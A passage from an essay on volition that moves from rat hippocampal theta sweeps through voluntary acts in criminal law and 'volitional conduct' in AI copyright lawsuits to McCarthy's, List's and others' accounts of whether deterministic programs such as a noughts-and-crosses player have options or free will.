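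The alternation may not depend on the rat having a choice. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded from 16 rats searching an open square for scattered food. The sweeps still alternated left and right, about 24 degrees to either side of where the head pointed. They extended into places the rats had never visited and could not reach, and they continued during sleep. A computer model in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* shows how plain left-right scanning could look like planning at a T-shaped junction. Johnson and Redish could therefore have seen a routine scan that happened to line up with the two paths.

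Results from 2026 suggest that goals can redirect the scan. Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues found in *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit* that the scanning adapted to what the rats were doing. *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* (Mesa, 2026) reports that when these rats chased food on a string, their sweeps narrowed towards the food. If a rat lost track of the food, its sweeps turned towards the food before the rat did. Edvard Moser, who worked on the study, is inclined to describe this as attention. David Redish, who did not take part, says goal-directed sweeps are probably some sort of planning signal.

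*Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) draws on recordings from five rats in a maze of small movable platforms. A rat waited on one platform for about ten seconds until two neighbouring ones rose, then had to choose between them. While it waited, its hippocampal theta sweeps tended to point towards the remembered goal, even when it was facing or moving another way. After the researchers allowed for distance from the goal, the sweeps pointed towards it more strongly before correct choices than before incorrect ones. When the goal moved, the sweeps shifted towards the new one.

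The link with correct choices makes it more likely that the sweeps help the rat to plan, but the study used only five rats and did not interfere with the sweeps, so it cannot show that they do. The study is also better evidence that rats keep a goal in mind than that they compare options, because the rats did not know during the wait which two platforms would rise, and the direction of a sweep did not predict which way they would go next. To test for comparison, experimenters could combine the two lines of research. They could spoil the food at the end of one path and record the sweeps when the rat next paused at the junction. If disrupting the sweeps then sent the rat back to the spoiled food, this would suggest that it needed them to compare the paths.

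## Voluntary acts in criminal law and volitional conduct in copyright law

Courts sometimes have to decide whether a defendant acted voluntarily, though they cannot repeat the situation with different rewards, as experimenters do with rats. American criminal law and copyright law both rely on some idea of volition, and neither requires anyone to settle whether determinism is true. Criminal guilt requires a voluntary act or a failure to act. Direct copyright infringement requires "volitional conduct", and some AI companies now argue that the conduct behind an infringing output is their users', not their own.

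### Effort or determination

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, completed the Model Penal Code in 1962 for state legislatures to adopt or adapt. Under section 2.01, printed in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, a person is guilty only if his conduct includes a voluntary act, or the omission of an act he was physically capable of performing. Four kinds of behaviour do not count as voluntary:

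- a reflex or convulsion
- a movement during unconsciousness or sleep
- conduct during hypnosis or resulting from hypnotic suggestion
- any other movement that does not come from the person's own "effort or determination", whether conscious or habitual

"Determination" here means resolve, not determinism. *Consciousness and the Criminal Law's Voluntary Act Requirement* (2002) objects that the Code gives examples of what is and isn't voluntary but never defines the word. Hawaii adopted a version of the section, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-201* treats effort and determination as the general test behind the other exclusions. That comes closer to a definition, but it isn't easy to check, since the committee member raises her arm with hardly any effort and nobody can measure her resolve.

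The word "habitual" does more work, because it makes a person's habits voluntary, including the committee member's habit of voting with her party.

Earlier lawyers had made willing central to the definition of a voluntary act. The Victorian judge James Stephen, quoted in *Is there an act requirement in the criminal law?*, described such an act as motion "accompanied or preceded by volition and directed toward some object". If that volition is itself an act, the definition is open to Ryle's regress. The Code avoids the word "volition" and deals with the person's object separately, in section 2.02, which covers whether someone acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. A driver who carelessly runs a red light has therefore acted voluntarily without meaning to run it.

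The Code also covers refraining, through its rules on omission and possession. Suppose a stranger slips a packet of drugs into a traveller's coat. The traveller's possession counts as an act only once he has known about the packet for long enough to get rid of it. He must have an option, meaning the knowledge, time and physical ability to do so. The rule doesn't depend on whether he could have thrown the packet away had the state of the world been exactly the same.

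### A drive in the night

One night in 1987, Kenneth Parks fell asleep at home in Ontario, then got up, drove about 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house, killed his mother-in-law and badly injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and said he thought he had killed people. Experts testified that he had been sleepwalking, and a jury acquitted him. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992. Canadian law applies the same principle as the Model Penal Code, although Canada does not use the Code.

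Parks must have steered, braked and followed a route, so his movements responded to feedback much better than those of Davidson's climber. They also seem to have been directed at a goal. But he was apparently on good terms with his wife's parents and had no motive to hurt them, and nothing he cared about when awake stopped him. He lost control of his whole body, whereas the girl with the anarchic hand lost control of only one arm. The jury could not test this directly and relied on evidence such as sleep disorders in his family and abnormal patterns in recordings of his sleep.

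The Code uses sleep as a stand-in for this loss of control. Lack of awareness alone would not make an act involuntary. An awake driver on a familiar road may remember nothing of the last five miles, but he would still have braked if his passenger had shouted, and the Code would treat his driving as habitual and therefore voluntary.

Emil Decina's case shows how a court can look further back in time. Decina knew he was prone to epileptic seizures, and in 1955 he had one while driving in Buffalo and killed four children. New York's highest court held that he could face trial because he had chosen to drive despite the risk. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong states the rule that one voluntary act is enough, even if an involuntary one follows it. Under this rule alone, almost anybody would be convicted, including Parks, who had also done something voluntary earlier that evening. Decina's knowledge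 of the danger counted against him.

Most defendants cannot rely on the voluntariness requirement. Under an Australian government guide, Attorney-General's Department's *4.2 Voluntariness*, conduct is involuntary only in the "absence of all capacity for choice". Locke's drunkard would not meet this test, because he would turn back if the tavern were shut. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-200*, courts seldom have to consider voluntariness separately because it is usually obvious.

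### Impulses that nobody resisted

The Model Penal Code also proposed an insanity defence that covered people who act with effort and purpose but cannot stop themselves. The defence had two alternative prongs. Richard Bonnie, a law professor quoted by PsychiatryOnline, explained that a defendant met the cognitive prong if he could not appreciate that his act was wrong, and the volitional prong if he could not conform to the law. Either incapacity had to result from a mental disease or defect.

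In 1982 a jury found John Hinckley not guilty by reason of insanity for shooting President Ronald Reagan the year before. Psychiatric News reports that his lawyers successfully argued that he had acted from an "irresistible impulse", though the verdict did not show which prong of the insanity test had persuaded the jury. Members of Congress introduced more than 40 bills to abolish the defence, according to Donohue, Arya and colleagues. The American Psychiatric Association wanted to keep the defence but drop its volitional prong. It argued that the line between an irresistible impulse and one that a person failed to resist was "probably no sharper than that between twilight and dusk".

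The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dropped the volitional prong in *United States v. Lyons* in April 1984. According to Mossman, it was following recommendations from the psychiatrists and the American Bar Association. Robert Lyons, charged with obtaining narcotics by fraud, said that he had become addicted to prescribed painkillers and that the drugs had damaged his ability to obey the law. The majority thought medicine had no reliable way to measure such an ability. Judge Alvin Rubin replied in his dissent that punishing someone for conduct he could not avoid is "punishment without fault".

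Congress settled the matter for all federal courts that October. Under the Insanity Defense Reform Act, a defendant must prove that a severe mental disease or defect left him unable to appreciate the nature and quality, or the wrongfulness, of what he did. Being unable to stop himself is no longer a defense in those courts, though some states kept a volitional test.

Some impulses could be clearly irresistible even if, as the psychiatrists' comparison with twilight and dusk suggests, the line between irresistible and unresisted impulses is blurred. The association's own position statement on the defence, reproduced by Tulane University, accepts that serious mental disorders can substantially impair a person's capacity "to inhibit behavior that violates the law". The better argument is that a jury sees only one occasion on which the defendant did not resist, and would see the same thing whether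 or not he could have resisted.

Lawyers have long used a rough test of self-control, asking whether the defendant would have done the same with a policeman at his elbow. It resembles Nachev and Hacker's proposal to count the glasses of wine an alcoholic refuses. But a man who can wait five minutes for a policeman to leave may still be unable to go a month without a drug, so the answer depends on which of these the jury is considering. Such difficulties justify caution about expert testimony given after the event. They are a weaker reason to leave self-control out of a definition of volition, because a researcher can observe a patient on many occasions and change the incentives.

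### Whether the law needs free will

The American law professor and psychologist Stephen Morse has long argued that no doctrine of criminal law has free will as a criterion. In *The Non-Problem of Free Will in Forensic Psychiatry and Psychology* (2007), he objected to experts who tell courts that a defendant "lacked free will". Courts need to know whether the defendant acted, what he intended or knew, whether he could reason, and whether anyone compelled him. If determinism is true, it applies equally to Parks and to a hired killer, so it cannot explain why the law excuses only one of them.

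The psychologist Joshua Greene and the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen had already given a sceptic's reply in *For the Law, Neuroscience Changes Nothing and Everything* (2004). They agreed that legal doctrine does not need a will exempt from causes, but thought that public support for retribution depends on one. They imagined "Mr Puppet", a criminal whose genes and upbringing scientists had designed to make him very likely to commit a crime. He is rational and knows what he is doing, so he meets the legal criteria for responsibility. Yet many people feel that he deserves less blame, and Greene and Cohen argued that everybody is like him except that no scientists planned their lives.

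Some lawyers do rely on ordinary beliefs about freedom. *Consciousness and the Criminal Law's Voluntary Act Requirement* treats common-sense views about free will as valid until disproved. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the requirement of criminal intent is as universal in mature legal systems as "belief in freedom of the human will". Morse is right about what a jury has to decide, while Greene and Cohen may be right about why people think the guilty should suffer. The voluntary-act requirement would survive either way, because Greene and Cohen would still punish people to deter crime, and the threat of punishment does little to prevent a convulsion.

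### Who makes the copy

Copyright law uses the word "volition" for a different reason. Direct infringement, which means making or distributing the unlawful copy oneself, does not require knowledge or intention, so on a strict reading the owner of a public photocopier would infringe whenever a customer copied a novel.

In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a federal court in California considered whether an internet provider directly infringed copyright when a critic of Scientology posted church texts through its computers, which automatically copied every message. The judge compared the provider to the owner of a copying machine and held that direct infringement needs "some element of volition or causation", a phrase the National Law Review quotes in discussing AI.

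In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), another court applied the idea to a cable company that recorded programmes on its own servers when subscribers pressed a button at home. The court held that the subscriber made the copy. It distinguished asking a shop assistant, who then chooses to operate the copier, from giving a machine a command that it carries out automatically. "Volitional" here has something close to its ordinary sense, since the assistant could have refused.

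The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that sense in *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Giganews, Inc.* (2017). Perfect 10, which owned the rights to adult images, had sued Giganews, whose servers stored and passed on users' messages. The court explained that "volition" here means that the defendant was the proximate cause of the copying (a cause close and important enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible), rather than an "act of willing or choosing". Giganews was not the proximate cause, because Perfect 10 could not show that Giganews had controlled the copying beyond running its service, instigated it, or selected any of the material.

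Automation alone does not protect a company. The Ninth Circuit had earlier held that Google's display of small versions of Perfect 10's pictures in search results was direct infringement on the face of it, although Google probably had a defence. Google's computers did this automatically too, but Google itself had initiated and controlled the storage and display of the pictures. Selecting and starting are the two parts of volition, so the court kept more of the concept than its disclaimer suggests, although it dropped the requirement that a mind do the selecting.

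### Study guides, search answers and pictures

Quizlet offers study tools that run on language models from OpenAI and Google. A publisher of nursing courses sued Quizlet after finding its material in the output. In *Barkley and Associates, Inc. v. Quizlet, Inc.* (2026), Judge Wesley Hsu of the US District Court for the Central District of California decided for Quizlet on 14 July. A Quizlet witness had testified that the summaries in its study guides were "not user generated" because AI wrote them. Hsu held that this was consistent with students using the AI as a tool, and that the volitional conduct was the students' because they had uploaded or picked the flashcards and asked for the guides. The publisher's motion for reconsideration was still pending on 10 August, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Quizlet wins summary judgment* (2026).

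Hsu relied partly on Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Scalia wrote that such cases usually depend on whether the company or its customer selects the copyrighted content. That test suits Quizlet's study guides because a guide changes when the student swaps the flashcards.

Thompson Coburn's *Education Platform Liability in the AI Era* (2026) contrasts Quizlet with another study site, Course Hero, which lost a jury verdict of $75.3 million in March. The contrast reveals little about volition, because nearly all the money was for removing or falsifying copyright notices. Only $114.85 was for infringement.

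Perplexity, whose AI search engine writes answers from web pages, has made the user-control argument against several publishers. In February 2026 it told a New York court that any infringing output resulted from users' queries, not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity" (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits*, 2026). In March, Spencer West's *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* noted that no court had yet assessed the theory for a generative search engine. The newspapers replied in May that Perplexity could not blame users for a system it had built (Law360, *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, 2025). By late August, Perplexity was making a similar argument against CNN (Varona, *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*, 2026).

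The argument is weakest when the user has not asked for any particular work. Disney and Universal, which are suing the image generator Midjourney, say that a prompt naming no character can still produce one of theirs, according to Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back*. Someone who asks a shop assistant for "a superhero" and receives a copy of a Marvel poster did not select the poster. Midjourney did not select the character for the user either, but it chose the training pictures and built the system that turned the prompt into a particular image. Under Scalia's test, that makes the case for saying Midjourney did the copying stronger than the case for saying Quizlet did. The only dispute is whether the user or the company did the copying, and a court can decide that without asking whether the model has volition.

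The court has not yet ruled on this point in Midjourney's case. *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* (Clough, 2026) reports that, at a hearing on 23 November 2026, the judge was inclined to let the studios pursue a different claim, that Midjourney encouraged its users to infringe. Such indirect claims have become harder to win since the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony* earlier that year. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that the internet provider in that case, which had received over 163,000 infringement notices, was not liable because it had neither induced infringement nor offered a service tailored to it. The decision gives copyright owners more reason to argue that the AI company itself made the copy.

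The New York Times lost its contributory claim against OpenAI in August 2026 but kept its direct one, according to Mondaq's *AI Litigation Roundup*. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that publishers were still waiting for a summary-judgment ruling in their case against OpenAI. The main dispute is over fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. A judge could decide that question without deciding who did the copying. An earlier ruling against OpenAI did not address volition either. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reported that the judge let authors proceed because two ChatGPT outputs resembled George R.R. Martin's novels closely enough.

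### What each body of law keeps

Criminal law requires a movement to come from the agent's own effort or habit, and for an omission it requires that the agent was physically able to do otherwise. It treats purpose as a separate question and does not require the agent to approve of his own motives. Since 1984, the federal insanity defence has also disregarded whether the defendant could resist an impulse. Volitional conduct in copyright law requires selecting material and starting the copying, but not effort, awareness or intention, so a company can engage in it through servers that nobody is watching.

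A man who photocopies a novel while sleepwalking has performed no voluntary act under the Model Penal Code. Under the reasoning in *Giganews*, though, his conduct seems volitional, because he alone chose the book and pressed the button, and so caused the copying. A court might still excuse him, since other parts of civil law generally don't hold people liable for what they do in their sleep, but it would need a reason other than lack of causation.

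## What it takes for a game-playing program to have options

Juries in criminal cases usually don't need a definition of "able" to decide whether a person was physically able to do otherwise. A programmer who wants a machine to choose between actions does need one, because the machine has to work out what its options are. A deterministic machine may seem to have only one option.

A simple noughts-and-crosses program with no randomness always makes the same move from the same state. Suppose it is playing crosses and has the top-left and top-middle squares, while its opponent has the left and centre squares of the middle row. If the program takes the top-right square, it wins. Taking the middle-right square would block the opponent and should lead to a draw, while taking any square in the bottom row would let the opponent win at once. The program takes the top-right square, as it always does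 from this state. In what sense, if any, could it have taken another?

### Disconnecting the wires

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, treated the world as a set of automata, simple machines that send signals to one another. Each machine's present state determines the signals it sends, and its present state and the signals it receives determine its next state. The whole system is therefore deterministic. To find out what one machine can do, we disconnect its outgoing wires from it and send our own signals along them to the other machines. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of signals on those wires would do so, even if it will not send them.

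The worked example has three parts. Part 2 keeps a running total that starts at 0. At each step it adds the number from Part 1 and twice the number from Part 3. Part 1 sends 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, and Part 3 always sends 0. The table shows the total, and what it would be if we replaced a single signal at the first step.

| | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
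|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Part 1 sends 1 instead of 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Part 3 sends 1 instead of 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The total is never 1. Part 1 can make it 1, because sending 1 at the start would do so, but its state makes it send 2. Part 3 cannot make it 1, because Part 1's signal already takes the total to 2 and no signal can be negative. McCarthy (2000) returned to this example and described Part 1's position as "I can, but I won't", words he credited to Sarah McCarthy, aged four.

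The same is true of the noughts-and-crosses program. If we disconnect the wire that carries its move to the board and feed in "middle right" instead, a cross appears in that square. In this sense the program could have moved there, although nothing in its state would have made it do so.

What a system can do depends on where we cut into it and supply the signals ourselves. McCarthy and Hayes imagined a person made up of several parts. If we cut at his joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would carry him over it. If we cut at the nerves leading to his muscles, he can't jump that high, but he can ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned. He can't dial the President's secret number, because he doesn't know it, only if we cut further in, at an imagined "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain. They thought each of these senses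 of "can" was useful and that nobody should look for a single best one. The program can draw a cross on top of a nought if we cut at the screen, but it has only five options if we cut just after the part that picks an empty square.

When a program has an opponent, we need to know what it can achieve against moves it doesn't control. We could require one fixed sequence of outputs that works whatever the opponent does, or let the outputs depend on the opponent's moves. In noughts and crosses, a fixed list of squares fails once the opponent takes one of them. If we let the program's moves depend on the opponent's, it can always get at least a draw from an empty board, though it can't force a win.

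Under this definition, a program's options depend only on its position in the game, regardless of how the program works. A program that always takes the last empty square could win from the same position, even though it would take the bottom-right square and lose. Such a program has options but does nothing we would call choosing between them.

### Working out the consequences

McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, added a condition about what happens inside. A system has this kind of free will if one part of it computes the possible actions and their consequences, and another part then picks the action with the consequences it prefers. For two actions, the rule is:

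Choose(a₁, a₂) = a₁ if the actor prefers Result(a₁) to Result(a₂), and otherwise a₂.

McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who prefers any situation in which he is richer. One action would leave him with $2 million and the other with $1 million, so he takes the first. The theory of results covers both actions, but only the rule for choosing determines which one John will take. McCarthy thought the sensation of free will arises because a person can notice the stage when they have listed the possibilities but not yet chosen.

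The noughts-and-crosses program meets this definition if it tries each of the five empty squares on a copy of the board and scores the results. Top right gets 1, middle right gets 0, and each bottom square gets −1. It then plays the square with the highest score.

Another program could make the same moves by looking up each position in a table, since noughts and crosses has few enough positions to list. McCarthy denied that this program has free will in his sense, because it compares nothing. The computer scientist Ken Thompson had built tables of this kind for chess endings with five or fewer pieces. A program that searched through possible moves until five pieces were left, and then used Thompson's tables, would therefore lose its free will towards the end of the game, even if it played better from then on. Similarly, McCarthy pointed out that when people train, they often replace comparing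 consequences with an automatic response, because comparing is too slow.

McCarthy concluded that whether a system has this free will depends on its structure and not just on its behaviour. An experimenter could still learn much about that structure by using outcome devaluation, a method from research on rats. If we reverse the scores so that losing counts as best, the searching program no longer takes the top-right square, but the table program still does. A much larger table, with a separate list of moves for every goal we might set, would also pass this test. But the more goals and positions we try, the harder it becomes to build a table that passes, and McCarthy noted that nobody could build one even for ordinary chess.

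### More choices and fewer

McCarthy held that free will comes in degrees, and that a car has none, a chess program has a little and a human being has a lot. The usual chess program tried one move after another and compared only their scores. A human player compares what the moves would lead to, and can also think about the whole set of available moves. Players call a position "cramped" if nearly every move is disastrous, and they try to cramp an opponent even when they see nothing else wrong with the opponent's position. In McCarthy's view, a program that could reason like this would have more free will and might play as well as the usual program with far less computation.

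McCarthy also proposed a way to compare situations. One situation is at least as free as another if any outcome a person could bring about with a single action in the second could also be brought about with a single action in the first. This measures the range of outcomes open to someone, rather than how well they can think about them. He remarked that East Germany denied its citizens choices in this sense, but not the kind of freedom that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

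McCarthy thought that almost no animal behaviour meets his definition. A frog that flicks out its tongue at a fly isn't comparing the results of catching it and leaving it alone. But he called this view a "prejudice" and described a finding that would change his mind. Suppose that tasting different flies activates an area of the frog's brain in different ways, and that seeing a fly produces a weaker version of the activity that tasting it would. If a frog that saw two flies imagined the taste of each in turn, and then chose consistently by taste, McCarthy would accept that frogs have free will in his sense. The recordings of rats at a T-shaped junction, published two years later, don't meet this test because they show places rather than what the rat expects to enjoy there.

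McCarthy was less certain about apes, because Dennett had told him of experiments in which they seemed to compare consequences. He suggested testing this with a lever that pushes a prize off the left or right side of a shelf. The prize then bounces off six movable baffles and lands near the ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 possible arrangements. If an ape learned on 32 of them and then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it could follow the bounces in its mind. The experimenter would need to make sure that the last baffle alone didn't determine where the prize landed, since otherwise an ape could learn to watch only that one.

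### Four states of one program

List requires more for free will than comparing consequences. He thinks three conditions, perhaps with some fine-tuning, are jointly necessary and sufficient for it: intentional agency (acting on beliefs and desires), alternative possibilities, and causal control over which of them happens.

Determinism seems to rule out alternative possibilities. If the program's complete state fixes its next move, it never reaches a point where more than one move is possible. List replies that what is possible from a state depends on how finely we describe it.

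Suppose the program moves first in a new game and scores the top-left and bottom-right corners equally, above every other square. It breaks the tie with a counter that repeatedly runs from 0 to 3. If we define the program's micro-state as the counter's reading, it has four micro-states. The table shows how a coarser description groups them at the start of the turn and after the program has settled on a corner.

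| Counter | Coarse state at the start of the turn | Coarse state after settling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First move, two corners tied | Set on top left |
| 1 | First move, two corners tied | Set on top left |
| 2 | First move, two corners tied | Set on bottom right |
| 3 | First move, two corners tied | Set on bottom right |

Each micro-state leads to only one move. But all four micro-states belong to the same coarse state at the start of the turn, so either move can follow from that coarse state. A system can therefore be both deterministic in its fine detail and open at a coarser level.

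List uses "causal control" to mean that a person's mental states are difference-making causes of their actions. A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if the person would not have performed the action without that state, and would still have performed it with that state in other similar circumstances. His example is an intention to vote "yes" in a committee, which makes the difference to whether the person's arm goes up.

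Suppose the counter stood at 0 and the program played top left. If the program had not been set on top left, it would have played bottom right. If it had been set on top left with the counter at 1, it would still have played top left. Being set on top left is therefore a difference-making cause of the move. The counter's exact reading is not, because a reading of 1 would have led to the same move. For the same reason, List thinks the exact state of a voter's brain is too detailed to explain why her arm went up.

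McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, had already proposed a similar test. On this test, an action that follows from the belief "I should do X now" is free if changing that belief to "I shouldn't do X now" would have prevented it. This requires a theory in which we can change one belief and leave the rest alone. McCarthy didn't think we need to know what the whole world would have been like if that belief had been different.

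### Tossing a coin

A tossed coin is also open at the coarse level. Its exact speed and spin may fix how it lands, but if we know only that someone has tossed it, either side can come up. The coin even "can" come up tails in McCarthy and Hayes's sense, because we could replace its output with tails. Nobody thinks that the coin chooses. Openness at the coarse level doesn't rule it out, but List can still exclude it because it has no beliefs or desires and so isn't an intentional agent.

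The coin also reveals a weakness in my example of the counter. The program could take either corner only because it scores them equally, and the counter then settles the choice as a coin would. When the program can win by taking the top-right square, it makes that move on all four readings of the counter. In that case, a coarse description that includes the board and the program's scores allows only one move. It would be odd if a system had options only when it had no reason to prefer one of them.

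List clearly does not think that reasons take options away. When asked to renounce his criticism of the Church, Martin Luther supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett took this as evidence that a free choice does not require alternatives. List answers that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

To apply the argument about levels to Luther, we must either leave his values out of the coarse description or find a micro-state that includes them and still leads him to recant. List has another argument that avoids this difficulty. When we explain what people do by their goals, as political scientists do with votes, we assume that they had several options, evaluated them and chose one on that basis. On this argument, we attribute options to an agent because our best explanation of the agent assumes them, and the argument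 about levels only removes an objection. McCarthy and Hayes's test leads more directly to the same conclusion, that Luther could have recanted, because some sequence of his movements would have amounted to recanting.

### When another explanation will do

McCarthy counted chess programs as having free will because they compare the consequences of their moves. List does not attribute free will to a chess program that picks the legal move with the best score. He says we could describe the program as an agent that makes choices, but we could equally describe it as a device with a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. The second description includes no choices or alternatives and seems to explain the moves just as well. List would not attribute free will to a system unless viewing it as an agent was clearly the better explanation.

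The table compares three systems. List's verdicts on the lookup table and the coin follow from his reasons for refusing the chess program.

| | Could have done otherwise (McCarthy and Hayes) | Simple free will (McCarthy) | Free will (List) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program that compares moves | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noughts-and-crosses program that looks up its moves | Yes | No | No |
| Tossed coin | Yes | No | No |

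List's refusal is more convincing for noughts and crosses than for chess. We can write out the whole rule for noughts and crosses as a table of positions and replies, but we can't do that for chess, so in practice we have to describe the rule as "make the move that scores highest". In a footnote, List concedes that someone might then say this description still involves a choice. He also allows that if non-intentional explanations of an AI system were too complex to be practical, the case for calling it a choice-making agent would resemble the human case. Non-intentional explanations of a strong chess program already seem close to being that complex.

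### Who is doing the explaining

If volition depends on which explanation is best, it may seem to depend on who needs the explanation. McCarthy imagined several observers of one chess program. Martians with superhuman computing power could predict its moves from the electronics, and someone with less power could predict them by running the same program on another computer. A human player might be able to rule out the disastrous moves but not tell which of two good ones the program would make, so only the human player needs to treat its next move as open. But Martians with enough computing power might not need to treat the human player's next move as open either.

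Dennett defines an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance." List sees the danger in this and instead treats the success of intentional explanations as evidence of agency. A driving licence is likewise evidence that someone can drive, but it doesn't give them the ability. If Martians could do without the intentional stance, people would still be agents, though the Martians would lack one kind of evidence for it.

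This correction is sensible, but it weakens List's case against the chess program. A man without a licence may still be able to drive, and a program we can explain without mentioning choices may still make them. We can also look inside the program for states that function as goals, and test whether those states make the difference to its moves. The results don't depend on the observer's computing power. List could answer that a move's score is too simple to count as a belief or a desire. That may be right, but it is an objection about what beliefs and desires are, and he would need to say what else a state must do to count as one.

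McCarthy accepted more openly that ascribing beliefs reflects the limits of what we can learn and compute. Even someone with a program's complete code may not know its present state, or may find simulating it too slow. But he thought some ascriptions were better than others. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, change sensibly as information comes in, explain how the system's behaviour serves its goals, and be no more numerous than necessary. He compared the task to breaking a cipher. Codebreakers never prove that a solution is the only one, but they almost never find a second unless the message is very short. A noughts-and-crosses program is like a very short message, since it does so little that several sets of beliefs might fit it equally well. This is a better reason than List's for caution about simple programs.

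McCarthy and Hayes had faced a similar problem, since different ways of dividing the world into parts can give different answers about what each part can do. In their example, one Martian watching a meeting treats all the heads as one part and all the bodies as another. A second Martian replies that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and will continue to do so after the meeting ends. They argued that systems can rarely be split into parts that exchange so few signals, and that when we find such a split, another equally good one is therefore very unlikely.

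### Whether a choice must be hard to predict

Some writers use unpredictability instead of options as the mark of free will. Lloyd argued in *A Turing test for free will* (2013) that even deterministic decision-makers cannot in general predict their own decisions. His proof adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop (the halting problem).

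Suppose a general method could always predict any decision-maker's yes-or-no decision within the time that the decision itself takes. We could then build a decision-maker that applies the method to itself and does the opposite of whatever the method predicts. The prediction would be wrong, so any method that correctly predicts every decision must sometimes take longer than the decision does. *Free agency and determinism*, which examines whether being the source of an action can be sensibly defined in computational terms, quotes Lloyd's conclusion that a decision-maker cannot know her decision in advance without in effect simulating the whole process.

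This result concerns methods that must work for every decision-maker, so it doesn't make each decision hard to predict. Anyone who looks at the board can tell that the noughts-and-crosses program will complete its row. The proof also counts steps of computation rather than seconds, so a faster machine can get through the same steps sooner. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain and announces their decision before they reach it, which he thinks would be demoralising.

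His proposed test for free will tests only for the impression of freedom, since he claims only that a decision-maker who passes it will tend to believe that it has free will, whether or not the world is deterministic. McCarthy and Hayes used the same ignorance of one's own future decision for a more practical purpose. A program that decides by reasoning has not yet worked out what it will do, so it is right to count every result that some sequence of its outputs could achieve as something it can do.

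Sanchis (2018), in *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, makes unpredictability part of the definition. He objects that McCarthy's account is too lenient because it admits chess programs. In his model, an agent makes a predictable choice, questions it, then chooses again at random. In his example, an agent that has to travel up to ten kilometres drives in rain, cycles when the sky is grey and walks in fine weather. On a fine day it settles on walking, but then a switch goes off for reasons the agent may not know, and it picks at random between walking, cycling, driving and staying where it is.

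We could meet this definition by adding a switch and a random-number generator to the noughts-and-crosses program. After the program settled on the winning square, the switch would trigger a random move, and it might take a bottom square and lose. Its moves would then depend less on its goal than before, so it is hard to see why this should give it volition it lacked before. One of Sanchis's aims is to build artificial characters, and sudden changes of mood may make those more lifelike. But as Lloyd points out, people usually toss a coin when they can't decide for themselves, and the coin then determines the decision.

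List rejects unpredictability as a requirement because people are often predictable precisely when they choose for reasons. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends know what kind of drink he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses it. He is right about volition. We can predict that the committee member will vote with her party because we know what she cares about. If we couldn't, we would have less reason to think that her vote depended on what she cares about.

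Unpredictability may also depend more on the observer than on the system. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, says that an agent can be deterministic inside and still look non-deterministic to other agents, because they can't check on it often enough to catch every change. He defines intent as selecting, from several courses of action, one whose outcome satisfies certain constraints. He defines free will as an agent's ability to make its own selection, without interference from others, from alternatives it has assembled itself. A car's automatic gearbox selects from gears that its makers supplied, so it seems to have intent in this sense but not free will. The noughts-and-crosses program is harder to classify, because it draws up its own list of empty squares at each turn, but its programmer wrote the rule for doing so.

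## A scale of volition from rocks to literate humans

McCarthy thought that a chess program had a little free will, and List would give it none. One way past such disagreements is to ask how much volition a system has, rather than whether it has any. In 2008 the cognitive scientist George Chadderdon proposed a scale for this in *Assessing Machine Volition*, with 13 steps from rocks to people who can write.

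Alan Turing proposed a single pass-or-fail test for machine intelligence. Chadderdon thought one criterion was too blunt and wanted a series of tests, each for one feature that an engineer could build or a neuroscientist could look for in a brain.

### Adaptive decision-making

Chadderdon is a compatibilist, but he avoids the phrase "free will" because it carries "historical metaphysical baggage". Readers easily take it to mean Chisholm's agent causation, which gives them little reason to look for mechanisms. The scale does not depend on determinism, since engineers could build its features with or without an element of chance.

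Chadderdon's first attempt at a definition was that a system has volition if it can behave differently in sufficiently similar surroundings. Only the surroundings have to be similar, not the whole state of the universe, so the difference in behaviour must come from inside the system. He thought this captured the sense in which a choice is the system's own.

Thermostats meet this definition. Many switch the heating on at, say, 19 degrees and off at 21, so at 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last. Chadderdon found it "troublingly inadequate" to put thermostats in the same class as people who plan and reflect. But requiring verbal planning would be too strict, because it would exclude a mammal finding its way back to its lair. He concluded that volition is a matter of degree, like being tall or bald.

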